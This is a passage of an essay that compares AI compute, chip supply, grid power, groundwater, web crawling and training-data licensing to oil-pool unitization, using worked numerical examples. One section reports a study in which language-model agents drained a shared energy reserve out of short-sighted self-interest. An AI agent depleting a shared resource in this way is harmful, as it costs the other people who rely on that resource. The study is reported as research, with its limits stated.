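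Oil that nobody drains can also be pumped later, while an idle chip-hour is lost. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years, or 35,040 hours. Each hour then costs about 86 cents, and a company that leaves 10,000 such chips idle for a week loses about $1.4 million. An oil unit often makes its owners richer by slowing production, but slowing a cluster only reduces the work it does. A government may have other reasons to slow AI development, but it can't save the unused hours for later.

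### Public clusters

Governments also buy chips and share them among researchers who can't afford their own. These clusters are more like an oil pool, because many groups draw on one machine and most want more time than they get.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that began as a pilot in 2024, offers time on federally funded machines and on services from private companies. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) describes how researchers apply. They submit a proposal of under three pages, which at least two reviewers assess. A committee with members from every provider then matches the successful proposals to machines, and may award a different amount from the one requested. Applicants get a decision within three months, and successful applicants must use their time within twelve months. According to the US National Science Foundation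 (NSF), the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, and a permanent operations centre will now take over from it.

Europe's public supercomputers work in a similar way. Wood (2025), in a presentation on EuroHPC, the European body that funds them, counted 30,324 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) and awards to 2,334 projects. For regular access, a committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals. Awards last one year, and projects can take up to four months to start. High demand may limit access to some machines, according to EuroHPC's call for AI science projects. Companies have separate routes, including a "Fast Lane" that offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about 70 GPUs for a month (EXCELLERAT, *Open calls and funding*).

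The shortage varies widely between programmes. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) had 19,475 units of GPU capacity for its 2025 competition and received requests for 43,862. It awarded 13,673 units, or 31 percent of the amount requested, up from 21 percent the year before. It left the remaining capacity for users without an award. In the United States, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) reports that 75 of 143 proposals won time on the Department of Energy's largest supercomputers for 2026. But ACCESS, which allocates time on NSF-funded machines, gave the average project 90 percent of its request in late 2024 and had time left over.

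Requests are a poor measure of need because, according to the Canadian alliance, most applicants ask for more GPUs than they need and then underuse them. Even so, the 2025 capacity would cover actual need only if that need were below 44 percent of the requests, so the shortage is probably real.

Adding capacity can end such a shortage of compute, whereas the oil in a pool can't be expanded. In Canada, the alliance tripled its capacity in ordinary processors between 2024 and 2025, from 232,560 units to 700,192. Requests rose by about 10 percent, and the share it met rose from 43 to 84 percent.

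Garrido-Merchán counts NAIRR and EuroHPC as compute held in common. But the institution running each programme can turn applicants away, whereas an oil owner cannot exclude neighbours from the pool. Each machine also already has a single operator, so the remaining question is how that operator should divide computing time.

### Queues and how users work them

Most shared clusters use a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and decides which one starts next. Many schedulers use "fair share", which lowers the priority of groups that have recently used a lot of computing time. The Kempner Institute's *Governance & Fairshare*, which covers a cluster at Harvard, guarantees access only as an average over several months, so a lab may get much more or less than its share on a given day.

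*The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model* (Arias) describes an arrangement very close to an oil unit. Ten New York institutions share 192 GPUs under one operator, each with a target share of the time. The scheduler gives each waiting job up to 50,000 points for its institution's low recent use, up to 10,000 for time in the queue and up to 5,000 for size. If a light user scores 45,000 for recent use and a heavy user scores 15,000, the light user's job goes first, because the heavy user can gain at most another 15,000 by waiting and submitting a large job. No institution can hold more than 96 GPUs at once.

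According to Harrison, in *Institutional allocations and job scheduling/preemption*, the consortium first gave each institution in turn a week of priority on 6 of the 13 servers, and that institution's jobs could interrupt other people's. The consortium switched fully to fair share in September 2025.

Users adapt to whatever rule the operator chooses. Empire AI counts each GPU as twelve ordinary processor cores because a user could otherwise request a GPU with no cores and appear to use almost nothing. In Britain, *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports that users habitually overstate how long their jobs will run, and recommends treating this as a permanent feature of the system. It draws on interviews with seven organisations that run or oversee public computing and a survey of ten people, mostly operators and funders.

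Other users submit many jobs together. Garénaux and Bodin (2026), in *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?*, studied two separate weeks of records from Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer whose newest GPUs were more than 90 percent occupied. Fewer than 150 bursts, each of more than 100 identical jobs, made up between 50 and 60 percent of all jobs. Many experiments repeat the same calculation with different inputs, so a burst isn't necessarily an attempt to game the queue. Jobs later in a burst waited longer, so the scheduler still seems to hold bursts back. Fair share can't easily explain this, because past use on Jean Zay still counts for half its weight after 14 days, but one burst stopped affecting the wait for the user's next burst much sooner than that.

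Chips can be underused even when the queue is full. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a ten-day study of one cluster, the median job that needed several GPUs waited two days, while the cluster used only 29 percent of its GPU computing power. Users had reserved chips and then made little use of them. Zachariadis and colleagues blame accounting that charges for reserved time instead of useful work, which they say rewards people for asking for too much. That is only partly right, because a group that reserves too much uses up its allocation faster, although it loses nothing until the allocation runs out.

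Fixed quotas can leave even more capacity idle. *DeepShare* (2026) examined a university cluster of 219 GPUs divided into twelve parts with fixed monthly quotas. Groups used up their quotas in bursts and then had to wait while GPUs sat idle. Average use over a week was 19.8 percent.

### Five groups on 10,000 chips

A hypothetical example shows what each rule does. Five groups share 10,000 chips for four weeks, or 40,000 chip-weeks, and each is entitled to a fifth. Groups C, D and E each need 2,000 chips for all four weeks. Groups A and B each have a training run that needs 4,000 chips working together for two weeks. Each group therefore needs exactly its share of 8,000 chip-weeks.

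Under first-come access, A applies early and reserves 4,000 chips for the whole month, in case its run takes longer than planned. With C, D and E, that fills the machine, so B can't start, and A's chips sit idle for the last two weeks. Under fixed quotas, every group gets only 2,000 chips, so neither A nor B can run its job.

Under a unit-style share, each group still owns a fifth of the month's time, but one operator decides when each group uses it. The operator lends group B's chips to group A for the first two weeks and A's chips to B for the last two. A can't keep its chips for the whole month because it has used its share by the end of the second week.

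| Rule | Group A | Group B | C, D and E together | Useful chip-weeks | Idle chip-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come | 8,000 | 0 | 24,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Fixed quotas | 0 | 0 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 16,000 |
| Unit-style share | 8,000 | 8,000 | 24,000 | 40,000 | 0 |

The unit-style share is clearly better here because A and B want the chips at different times. If both needed them in the first two weeks, the groups would want 14,000 chips in total, and the operator would have to make somebody wait. Owners in an oil unit rarely have this problem because barrels are interchangeable, but a group with a deadline in week three has no use for chips in week four. The operator can't tell from percentage shares whose deadline matters more. The groups could settle this by trading weeks or paying each other.

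The losses are also smaller than in an oil race, because bad rules waste this month's chip-hours but leave all 10,000 chips available next month. Better scheduling may recover most of the loss without any new institution. In simulations by Zachariadis and colleagues, simple scheduling rules, once tuned, performed nearly as well as a benchmark that had full information about every job. The simulations used American and synthetic workload records because no British operator could release its own in time.

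### AI agents and a shared reserve

Some of the users competing for shared resources may soon be AI agents, programs that make decisions and act over many steps. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested how such agents treat a shared energy reserve. In each run, four copies of one language model played households that had solar-style daytime surpluses, their own batteries and access to the reserve. The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity supply going and explained that heavy use could shrink the reserve for everyone, but did not ask the agents to protect it.

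The store refilled fastest when half full, like the fishing ground in the earlier example. The four households together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round from it. All three models kept the store healthy when it could replace at least that much each round. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, usually well before the last of the 24 rounds, and then had to buy power from the grid.

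The shortfall was only 1.83 kWh, or less than half a kWh per household, and each household's nightly demand was 10 kWh. The agents could have covered it by switching off some appliances or contributing more during the day. Even a purely selfish player would have done so, according to the researchers' calculations, if it gave enough weight to later rounds. The agents behaved as if they cared too little about the future. Telling the models to reason harder helped Gemini a great deal but made no significant difference to the other two.

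This evidence comes from agents in one artificial setting, so it doesn't show how companies would behave. The agents could not talk to each other, see what the others had taken, or make rules, and the researchers did not test any remedy. The results also apply poorly to chips, because the store refilled more slowly after the agents had drained it, while a cluster offers the same number of hours tomorrow however heavily people use it today.

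### Scarce chips in 2026

The supply of new chips is a better candidate for a shared pool than any one cluster, because every developer's chips come from the same few factories. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's installed AI capacity was doubling every seven months in spring 2026, and demand was growing even faster. Rents for four-year-old H100 chips had been falling but began to rise sharply. AI providers tightened usage limits, Anthropic most of all, and Anthropic's service often failed.

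Companies have responded by locking in supply. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* reports that Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon order Nvidia chips years ahead, and that rivals are making deals with one another. In one such deal, Elon Musk's company xAI, which could not use its Colossus 1 data centre, handed it over to Anthropic. The Second Thoughts essay cites an estimate that OpenAI had contracted for twice as much future capacity as Anthropic.

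Early orders can turn into a race to order more. Suppose a chipmaker has 100,000 chips, two developers each need 60,000, and the chipmaker divides the chips in proportion to orders. If both order 60,000, each gets 50,000. If one doubles its order to 120,000, it gets about 66,700 and the other about 33,300. The other then has a reason to do the same, which would return both to 50,000.

The two-lease race left 3 million barrels in the rock, but in the chip race the same 100,000 chips are delivered whatever the developers order. The harm is that the chipmaker receives orders for 240,000 chips when the real need is half that, and may build the wrong number of factories. A chipmaker can deal with this on its own by requiring customers to pay for whatever they order.

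High chip prices also help by paying for new factories and moving existing chips to whoever values them most, whereas high oil prices make each owner more eager to drain the pool. The Colossus 1 deal moved chips this way without an order from anyone. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) argues for going further, with public exchanges on which companies could buy, resell and hedge chip time. Today a buyer typically phones a provider for a quote.

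The proposed exchange would use combinatorial auctions, in which a buyer can bid on a package. One company might insist on an uninterrupted month, while another would accept scattered hours or an older chip at a lower price. The auction would find the combination of bids that makes the best use of every chip. This would solve groups A and B's timing problem, since the group with the more urgent deadline could outbid the other. Resale would also reduce the incentive to hoard.

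Most of the case for the exchange comes from Auctionomics and OneChronos, the two firms building it, and Salmon concedes that it could speed up demand more than supply and raise prices. A market also gives chips to whoever can pay, which is why universities need public clusters. But a unit over the whole supply would put one operator in charge of nearly every advanced chip. That operator could set the price, which an oil unit can't do because it controls only a small part of the oil market.

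Salmon compares the exchange to crude oil futures, which began trading around 1983. Futures contracts set prices for barrels that already have an owner or soon will. They did not stop neighbours from draining the same pool, which is what a unit is for. Chips already have owners, like oil that has reached the surface.

### Duplicate training runs

Critics of the AI race could point to a different kind of waste. Rival developers each spend billions of dollars training models that do much the same things, just as oil companies in East Texas drilled thousands of wells into a field that needed far fewer. Some invented numbers illustrate why the comparison is better than it first looks.

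Suppose a training programme costs $5 billion and has a 40 percent chance of producing a leading model, and that having at least one such model is worth $30 billion. One programme gains $7 billion on average, net of its cost. A second adds a net $2.2 billion, because it may succeed where the first fails. A third adds only $4.3 billion before its cost, so it loses about $0.7 billion.

A third company would still enter. If the three have equal chances at the prize, each expects about $7.8 billion in return for spending $5 billion. Only $4.3 billion of that is new value, and the third company takes the other $3.5 billion from its two rivals. An owner drilling extra wells in the two-lease example does the same thing.

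The main reply is that a second training run produces a different model, whereas a second well beside the first brings up the same oil. The Second Thoughts essay names five companies that have been able to spend billions on leading models. In its view, only OpenAI and Anthropic had much success, with Google well behind them. But the order can change quickly. According to the essay, nearly all insiders thought in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead of OpenAI, yet by spring the two were too close to rank. A regulator who had treated OpenAI's work that winter as a surplus well and stopped it would have prevented GPT-5.5, which is widely considered about as good as Anthropic's latest public model.

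The numbers above also leave out the benefits of competition. Having several good models gives customers a choice and keeps prices down, whereas surplus oil wells did nothing for motorists. Some of the spending is probably waste, but nobody can say in advance which training run to cut, while an engineer can often tell which well a pool doesn't need.

### The power grid

Data centres also draw on physical pools such as the grid, whose power lines and generators can serve only so much demand at once. Salmon points out that data centres now promise customers 99.999 percent uptime, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year, so they add to demand even when the grid is under most strain and wait longer for approval. A centre that promised 99 percent could switch off at those times, for up to 88 hours a year.

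Unlike an oil pool, the grid has an operator that can refuse a connection. Developers can still crowd the queue by applying in several places for a project they mean to build once, much as chip buyers inflated their orders. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires large projects to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and pay at least $100,000 for the first study.

Scarcity on the grid also raises other customers' electricity bills. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, partly because of data centres. Those payments burden households, but most of the money goes to power plants, which gives companies a reason to build more.

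### Groundwater in Texas

Groundwater is the closest parallel to oil, because Texas applies the same rule to both. In *Houston & Texas Central Railway v. East* (1904), a railway's new well drew 25,000 gallons a day and dried up a neighbour's household well. The Texas Supreme Court followed the English rule and let the railway keep pumping, partly because it thought the movement of underground water too mysterious to regulate. In 1999 the court kept the rule in a case against a company that bottled spring water, and left any change to the legislature.

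A data centre can need far more water than the railway did. Many centres cool their chips by evaporating water, and each litre that evaporates carries away about 2.4 megajoules of heat. A centre that used 100 megawatts and removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 940,000 gallons a day, nearly forty times what the railway pumped. Centres that recirculate their water use much less of it but usually use more electricity. Some centres buy water from a city, which may pump from the same aquifer, the water-bearing rock underground.

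Most premises of the argument for a unit hold for a data centre with its own wells. Neighbours can't stop the water under their land from flowing to the centre's wells, and where rain refills the aquifer slowly, a gallon that the centre pumps is lost to them. Racing to pump lowers the water level, which forces everybody to drill deeper and makes some clay layers compact, so that they never hold as much water again. A bargain between one company and hundreds of farms and households would be hard to reach.

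Groundwater doesn't need a single operator. It doesn't rely on dissolved gas to push it to the wells, so limits on pumping and well spacing can largely take the operator's place. Texas already has local groundwater conservation districts that may impose both, but they don't cover the whole state, and an aquifer can run beneath several of them. In *Edwards Aquifer Authority v. Day* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court borrowed from oil and gas law to hold that landowners own the water beneath them, so a district that restricts pumping too tightly may have to compensate them.

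An acreage limit would restrict how much water a data centre could pump. Suppose a district allows one acre-foot of water (about 326,000 gallons) per acre each year, and a company wants to run the 100-megawatt centre on 500 acres. It could pump about 446,000 gallons a day, less than half of the 940,000 that evaporative cooling would use, and would have to recirculate its water or pay other landowners for their allowances. Outside any district, it could pump the full amount and would owe the neighbours nothing for their dry wells, unless it wasted the water or acted out of malice.

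## AI training data as a shared pool

The main objection to treating training data like oil is Scholz's point that many companies can use the same data at once. After one AI developer copies a web page, the page is still there for others to copy. Economists call such a good non-rival. A unit could not save any text, because fast copying does not make text unrecoverable, as fast pumping can do to oil.

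A case for a unit therefore has to rest on something else that scraping, the automated copying of web pages, can use up. That might be the capacity of the servers that hold the pages, or the willingness of people and publishers to keep posting publicly.

### Crowded servers

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) that the bandwidth used to download its images, videos and other media had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. It attributed most of the growth to bots collecting images for AI models.

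Bots also cost more to serve than people. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, which makes them cheap to send. A page that nobody has requested lately has to come from a main data centre. People tend to read the same popular pages, while bots work through everything. Bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. If the two figures are comparable, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be served from a main data centre.

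*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites a controlled experiment that supports this explanation. Researchers sent simulated AI traffic to a server that stores copies of pages. The share of requests the server could not answer from its copies doubled when AI traffic made up a quarter of the total, and tripled when all the traffic came from AI.

The load from bots matters most when people also want the pages. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of his 1980 presidential debate on Wikimedia's site. Traffic doubled, which filled some of Wikimedia's internet connections for about an hour and slowed page loading for some readers. Wikimedia said bots had already taken up much of the spare capacity that should have absorbed the surge.

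Smaller hosts have less spare capacity. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes many open-source software projects struggling with the same traffic, including SourceHut, a site where programmers share code. New York University's Engelberg Center interviewed staff at museums, libraries and archives who were fighting off bots with very limited resources.

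Server capacity is rival, and a site can't easily keep bots out. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, point out that anyone can pretend to be a particular company's bot. Tweed (2026), in *New global API rate limits*, says that Wikimedia couldn't identify the senders of about a third of its API requests. In March 2026 it began to limit their request rate because the load was still unsustainable.

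But a server recovers as soon as the bots leave, and a site that can afford it can buy more capacity. The race costs site owners money and sometimes slows their pages, but it does not reduce the amount of text. Wikimedia's limits work like a production quota on an oil well, and a site can impose them without anyone else's consent.

### Ten crawls or one

If ten developers each copy every page of a million-page site once a week, the site sends them 10 million pages a week. If they shared one crawl, the site would send 1 million, and each developer would still have every page. The other 9 million requests are like surplus wells, because they cost money and produce nothing new.

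The developers could save even more by skipping pages that have not changed. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations*, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web, found that over half of crawling by legitimate bots goes to such pages. If half the million pages had not changed, a shared crawl that used a list of changed pages would need 500,000 requests, a twentieth of the original load. At a hundredth of a cent per request, the site's weekly cost would fall from $1,000 to $50.

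That saving doesn't require a state order. A site can publish its text as one large file, as Wikimedia does, and the non-profit Common Crawl copies much of the web every month and gives the result away. But Mueller, replying to readers, said that bots also scrape material that Wikimedia already offers in bulk. Companies prefer one tool that works on every site to a special method for each. Petrillo and Müller add that several teams in one large company may collect the same data because none of them can see what the others do. Wikimedia is also partly responsible, because it had offered no bulk copy of its images for over a decade, as a contributor to *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's newsletter, pointed out.

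A developer has little reason to spare a site's servers, since the site pays for them, but a charge for crawling would give it one. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) proposes a file in which a site states its terms for bots, together with software that checks a bot's identity and payment before sending the page. The software adds less than a thousandth of a second per request. At one of the paper's sample prices, $0.002 a page for AI training, ten weekly crawls of the million-page site would cost the developers $20,000, and one shared crawl would cost $2,000.

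The developers would then want to share, but the site would lose $18,000 a week in fees. The site would do better to charge for using its text than for each request. Cloudflare had let sites charge per crawl since 2025, and it announced in *Making AI search smarter* that it was moving towards payment per use.

### The closing of the open web

Websites used to let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent visitors back. Cloudflare measures how many pages a company's bots request for each visitor the company sends. Chowdhury gives the ratios for mid-2026 as about 5 for Google, 190 for Perplexity, the high hundreds for OpenAI and below 2,000 for Anthropic, down from 286,000 in January 2025. A crawl of the million-page site would correspond to 200,000 visits at a ratio of 5 and 500 visits at a ratio of 2,000. The figures probably overstate the gap, because visits from phone apps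 often don't show their source. Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking and charging bots.

Many sites have responded by trying to keep bots out. Most use robots.txt, a text file listing pages that bots should avoid, though bots can ignore it. Chowdhury cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 web domains behind three widely used collections of training text. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text that robots.txt files placed off limits to AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5 percent. Among the most actively maintained sites, it passed a quarter. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers between July 2025 and January 2026. Cloudflare announced in *Your site, your rules* (2026) that from 15 September 2026 it would block training bots by default on new customers' pages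 that carry advertising.

Developers have a reason to race to copy sites before they close, because they keep the copies. But a closed page still exists, and its owner can sell access to it. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a July 2026 Cloudflare report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, lists more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. The main losers are archives and researchers, whom many sites block along with everyone else even though serving them would cost very little.

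Google is harder to shut out. Weiss and colleagues say that Google sends about 88 percent of the visitors that sites receive from referrals and uses one bot for both search and AI. A site that refuses the bot disappears from Google's search results.

A deeper worry is that people will stop writing for the open web, which would be a real loss of the resource, much like the loss of pressure in an oil pool. The evidence is strong for the first step in that process and weaker for the later ones.

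AI answers seem to reduce visits to websites. Chowdhury reports a Pew Research Center study that recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. Users clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of searches that showed an AI summary and 15 percent of those that did not. Google may show summaries for questions that need fewer clicks anyway, so this comparison can't prove that the summaries caused the difference. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More* (2026) describes a better test by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, who used the gradual introduction of Google's summaries to compare Wikipedia's language editions. They estimate that the summaries reduced search traffic to English Wikipedia.

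Whether fewer visits lead publishers to write less is much less certain. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) covers news sites mostly up to May 2024. About three-quarters of the top publishers had blocked AI crawlers. In the six weeks after blocking, their weekly visits fell about 7 percent compared with publishers that had not blocked. Records of people's own browsing showed a similar fall, though with a wide margin of error. Publishers chose when to block, so other changes at those sites could explain part of the drop, but some publishers later let the crawlers back in.

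Zhao and Berman also found no sign that publishers were cutting newsroom hiring, as editorial jobs made up a growing share of their job advertisements. But Google introduced its AI summaries in May 2024, so the damage may have come later. The signs are worse for volunteers. Zhao and Berman cite studies by Burtch and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues that document falling contributions to online knowledge communities after generative AI arrived.

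Even if AI discourages writers, a shared crawl would not help them. Visits fall because people read the AI's answer instead of the page. A single developer with one crawler and one chatbot could draw away as many readers as ten developers do. A remedy would have to send money or readers back to writers.

### Who would join the unit

Publishers resemble landowners because they hold the raw material, and developers resemble drilling companies because they turn it into something they can sell. But an oil company joins a unit with a lease, which gives it a tract to contribute and a basis for its share. Most developers have no equivalent of a lease. Those that have signed licences with publishers usually can't keep others out, since a newspaper can sell the same archive to all of them. Developers would therefore have no tracts to combine in a unit.

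Publishers have something to contribute to a pool, but few of them drain one another. They come closest to it when their texts are close substitutes. Suppose a newspaper breaks a story and ten other sites retell it by evening. Copyright protects the newspaper's wording but not the facts. If the newspaper blocks AI developers' bots, a developer can still learn most of the story from the other sites, so the newspaper gives up a fee and protects very little. An owner who leaves oil for a neighbour to pump is in a similar position. A specialist archive whose material nobody retells does not have this problem.

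Ownership of the material can also be unclear. Reddit, a discussion site, controls access to its pages but does not own the copyright in its users' posts. Similarly, in oil law, one person can own a farm's surface and another the minerals below. A licence for Reddit's posts would have to specify whether the fee belongs to the company, the users or both.

### Scraping and training law in 2026

American law on scraping public pages resembles the rule of capture. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that, under a federal appeals court's reasoning in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the main federal computer-access statute probably doesn't cover pages open to everyone. A site has a better claim in contract if the visitor clicked to accept its terms, and LinkedIn won on that ground. Bypassing a technical barrier may violate a separate copyright statute.

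A site can also sue for trespass, but courts have generally required proof that the bot burdened its computers. A bot that copies every page without slowing the server therefore generally avoids liability for trespass, like a neighbour who drills competently along the property line and spills nothing. Atkinson argues in *In the Mood to Exclude* (2025) that courts should also count a website's lost value when a bot gets past a serious barrier and draws away its readers. If courts accepted this, owners could exclude bots more easily, and the case for pooling the pages would be weaker.

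Copyright lets writers keep title to their work after it leaves their property, which oil owners could not do. AI developers argue that training is fair use, an exception in American law for certain kinds of copying. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that whether training is fair use depends on the case. As of May 2026 no appeals court had decided the question, although Atkinson counted more than 80 lawsuits against AI companies by January.

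The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies mine any work they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right. Britain's government proposed a similar exception in December 2024. Parliament then ordered the government, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, to report on the options.

### Licences that bind people who did not sign

If ten developers each want a licence from 1,000 publishers, they need 10,000 contracts. With a collective licence, one organisation grants a single licence covering the works of many rights holders and divides the fees among them. Each publisher and each developer then signs once, for a total of 1,010 contracts. The closest match to a compulsory oil unit is a collective licence that the law extends to rights holders who never agreed to it. The law can extend a licence in three main ways.

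Nordic countries began using extended licences around 1960, at first for broadcasting. An organisation that represents many of the rights holders in a field negotiates a licence, and the law applies it to those who never joined. They can claim payment on the same terms and can usually withdraw. The EU's 2019 directive lets every member state adopt the method, and Britain has had rules for it since 2014.

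Under a statutory blanket licence, the legislature gives the permission itself. Since 1909, for example, American law has let musicians record their own version of an already released song for a set fee, and the songwriter cannot refuse.

In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in their position. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works. A judge had held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Authors could leave the settlement and sue on their own. The settlement covered past copying and gave Anthropic no licence for future books.

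| Arrangement | Whose approval it needs | Can an objector leave? | Who sets the price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory oil unit | A regulator and, in most states, a large majority of owners | No | The plan, subject to the regulator | Future production |
| Extended licence | An organisation representing many rights holders | Usually | Negotiation | Future use |
| Statutory blanket licence | The legislature | No | The legislature or a body it names | Future use |
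| Class settlement | The named plaintiffs and a judge | Yes, by a deadline | Negotiation, subject to the judge | Usually past use |

An oil unit requires majority consent, like an extended licence, but allows no exit, like a statutory one. The law has good reason to deny an exit because an oil owner outside the unit can keep draining it, whereas a publisher outside a licence takes nothing from those inside. If 50 of the 1,000 publishers withdrew and every developer dealt with each of them directly, that would require 500 separate contracts and bring the total to 1,460, still far below the 10,000 needed if every publisher dealt with every developer. Allowing exit therefore does little harm unless the publishers with the most valuable text leave, and even then developers can pay them separately.

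### India's proposal

In December 2025 a government committee in India proposed a licence that copyright holders could not opt out of. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) describes a plan in which developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully and would pay a share of their revenue to a new central body. According to CADE's *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy*, the government paper considered a committee that would set the rates as a share of a company's global revenue.

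The plan goes further than most oil unitization laws. It gives rights holders no vote and requires no finding that separate deals are wasteful. It would also bind people who could easily negotiate for themselves.

It is still only a proposal. Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* reports that Nasscom, India's technology industry association and a member of the committee, dissented and asked for a free exception that rights holders could opt out of. The government took comments until 6 February 2026 and had promised a second paper by that month. On 4 October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee still had not prepared it. An Indian court finished hearing a news agency's case against OpenAI in March and reserved its judgment.

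### What rights holders object to

Rights holders object first to losing the power to refuse. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* notes that in 2024 the Indian government considered existing law sufficient, with developers needing permission for commercial use. Defenders of compulsory licensing can reply that developers can't find and bargain with millions of writers, most of whom would never receive an offer. That is a good argument for covering writers who don't respond, but a poor one for binding a publisher that has read the terms and refused. An extended licence with an opt-out would cover the writers and let the publisher leave.

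Some rights holders could also object to the price. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and the law sets the royalty at 1 percent, shared equally among a million registered works. Each work earns $100. A newspaper with 50,000 articles receives $5 million, so if it could have sold its archive for $20 million, it loses $15 million under the licence. A poet with one registered poem gets $100 that no developer would have offered. Large publishers therefore have strong reason to oppose a flat licence, as firms with the richest leases had to oppose oil units.

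A rate-setting body could use private deals to estimate a fair price, but a licence that nobody can refuse removes the reason to make them, so after a few years the body would have little evidence to work from. *Comments on the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, by the Indian research group CUTS, raises competition and market-design concerns about the plan and favours voluntary arrangements under predictable conditions.

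The plan might also miss many of the people it is meant to pay. LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025) says the new body would collect royalties for members and non-members alike. But rights holders would have to register their works to be paid, so writers who never hear of the scheme would get nothing, and someone would have to decide what to do with their royalties. Oil regulators have a similar problem with royalty owners who don't return their ballots. Open Future objects that the plan pays only copyright holders, even though the damage extends to the wider system that produces and shares knowledge. For example, the host of a free encyclopedia could not claim its server costs.

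### Dividing the fees

An organisation that collects one fee for many sources needs something like the participation factors of an oil unit. Near-copies make these factors difficult to set. Suppose a model can learn from three sources, each of which would add 60 to the model's value on its own. Source B is nearly a copy of source A, so the two together still add only 60. Source C covers a different subject and adds 60 whatever else the model has learned. All three together add 120.

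| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Value lost by removing the source | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 60 | 120 |

Equal shares underpay C, which supplies half the value but gets a third of the money. Paying each source for the value lost when it alone is removed gives A and B nothing, because the model can learn the same things from either one, and leaves half of the value undistributed.

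A source's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the sources could join. Three sources can join in six orders. A adds 60 in the three orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other three, so its average is 30. B's average is also 30, by the same reasoning. C adds 60 in every order, so its average is 60.

The row of removal values shows roughly what a market would pay. A developer that can buy B has no reason to pay much for A, and the owners of A and B would undercut each other until both sold for very little. A collective licence prevents this, so owners of near-substitutes might want one, while C's owner might not. Under such a licence, competing sellers would also be setting a price together.

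Shapley values can reward duplication, much as per-well quotas rewarded extra wells. If B's owner posts a second near-copy under another name, three sources share the 60 and each gets 20. B's owner then collects 40 instead of 30, and A's owner falls to 20. Shapley values also ignore who wrote the text first. If B copied A without permission, most people would want A's owner to have the whole 60, and copyright law would support that.

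### Estimating the shares for a large model

Calculating exact Shapley values would require training a model on every combination of sources. Three sources have seven combinations and 20 have 1,048,575. At $1 million per training run, which is cheap for a leading model, the runs for 20 sources would cost about a trillion dollars. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019 to estimate the values by sampling some of the orders in which sources could be added to the training data. A hundred random orders of 20 sources would need up to 2,000 runs, or $2 billion.

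Researchers have found approximations that take less computation. In 2024 Jiachen Wang and colleagues estimated the values during a single training run, by calculating at each step how much each piece of text improved the model's performance on a set of test questions. They demonstrated this on GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The estimate describes one run and depends on the test questions. Medical journals would score higher on a test of medical questions than on a test of coding questions, so the choice of questions matters as much as the choice of weights in an oil formula.

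The effect of a small source is also hard to measure because two training runs on identical data give slightly different models. If a model's test score varies by about 0.1 points from run to run by chance, and removing one newspaper lowers it by 0.01, researchers would need about 800 runs with the newspaper and 800 without it to be reasonably confident that the drop is real.

A licence could use such estimates for a few broad groups, such as news, books and computer code, and divide each group's money by a measure anyone can check, such as the number of original words. That would be crude, and Weiss and colleagues still describe the valuation of content as unresolved. Oil owners accept crude formulas because they would lose far more in a race to pump. A publisher underpaid by a crude formula has less reason to accept it, because it still has its text to sell.

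## Joint AI projects, agreed limits and antitrust law

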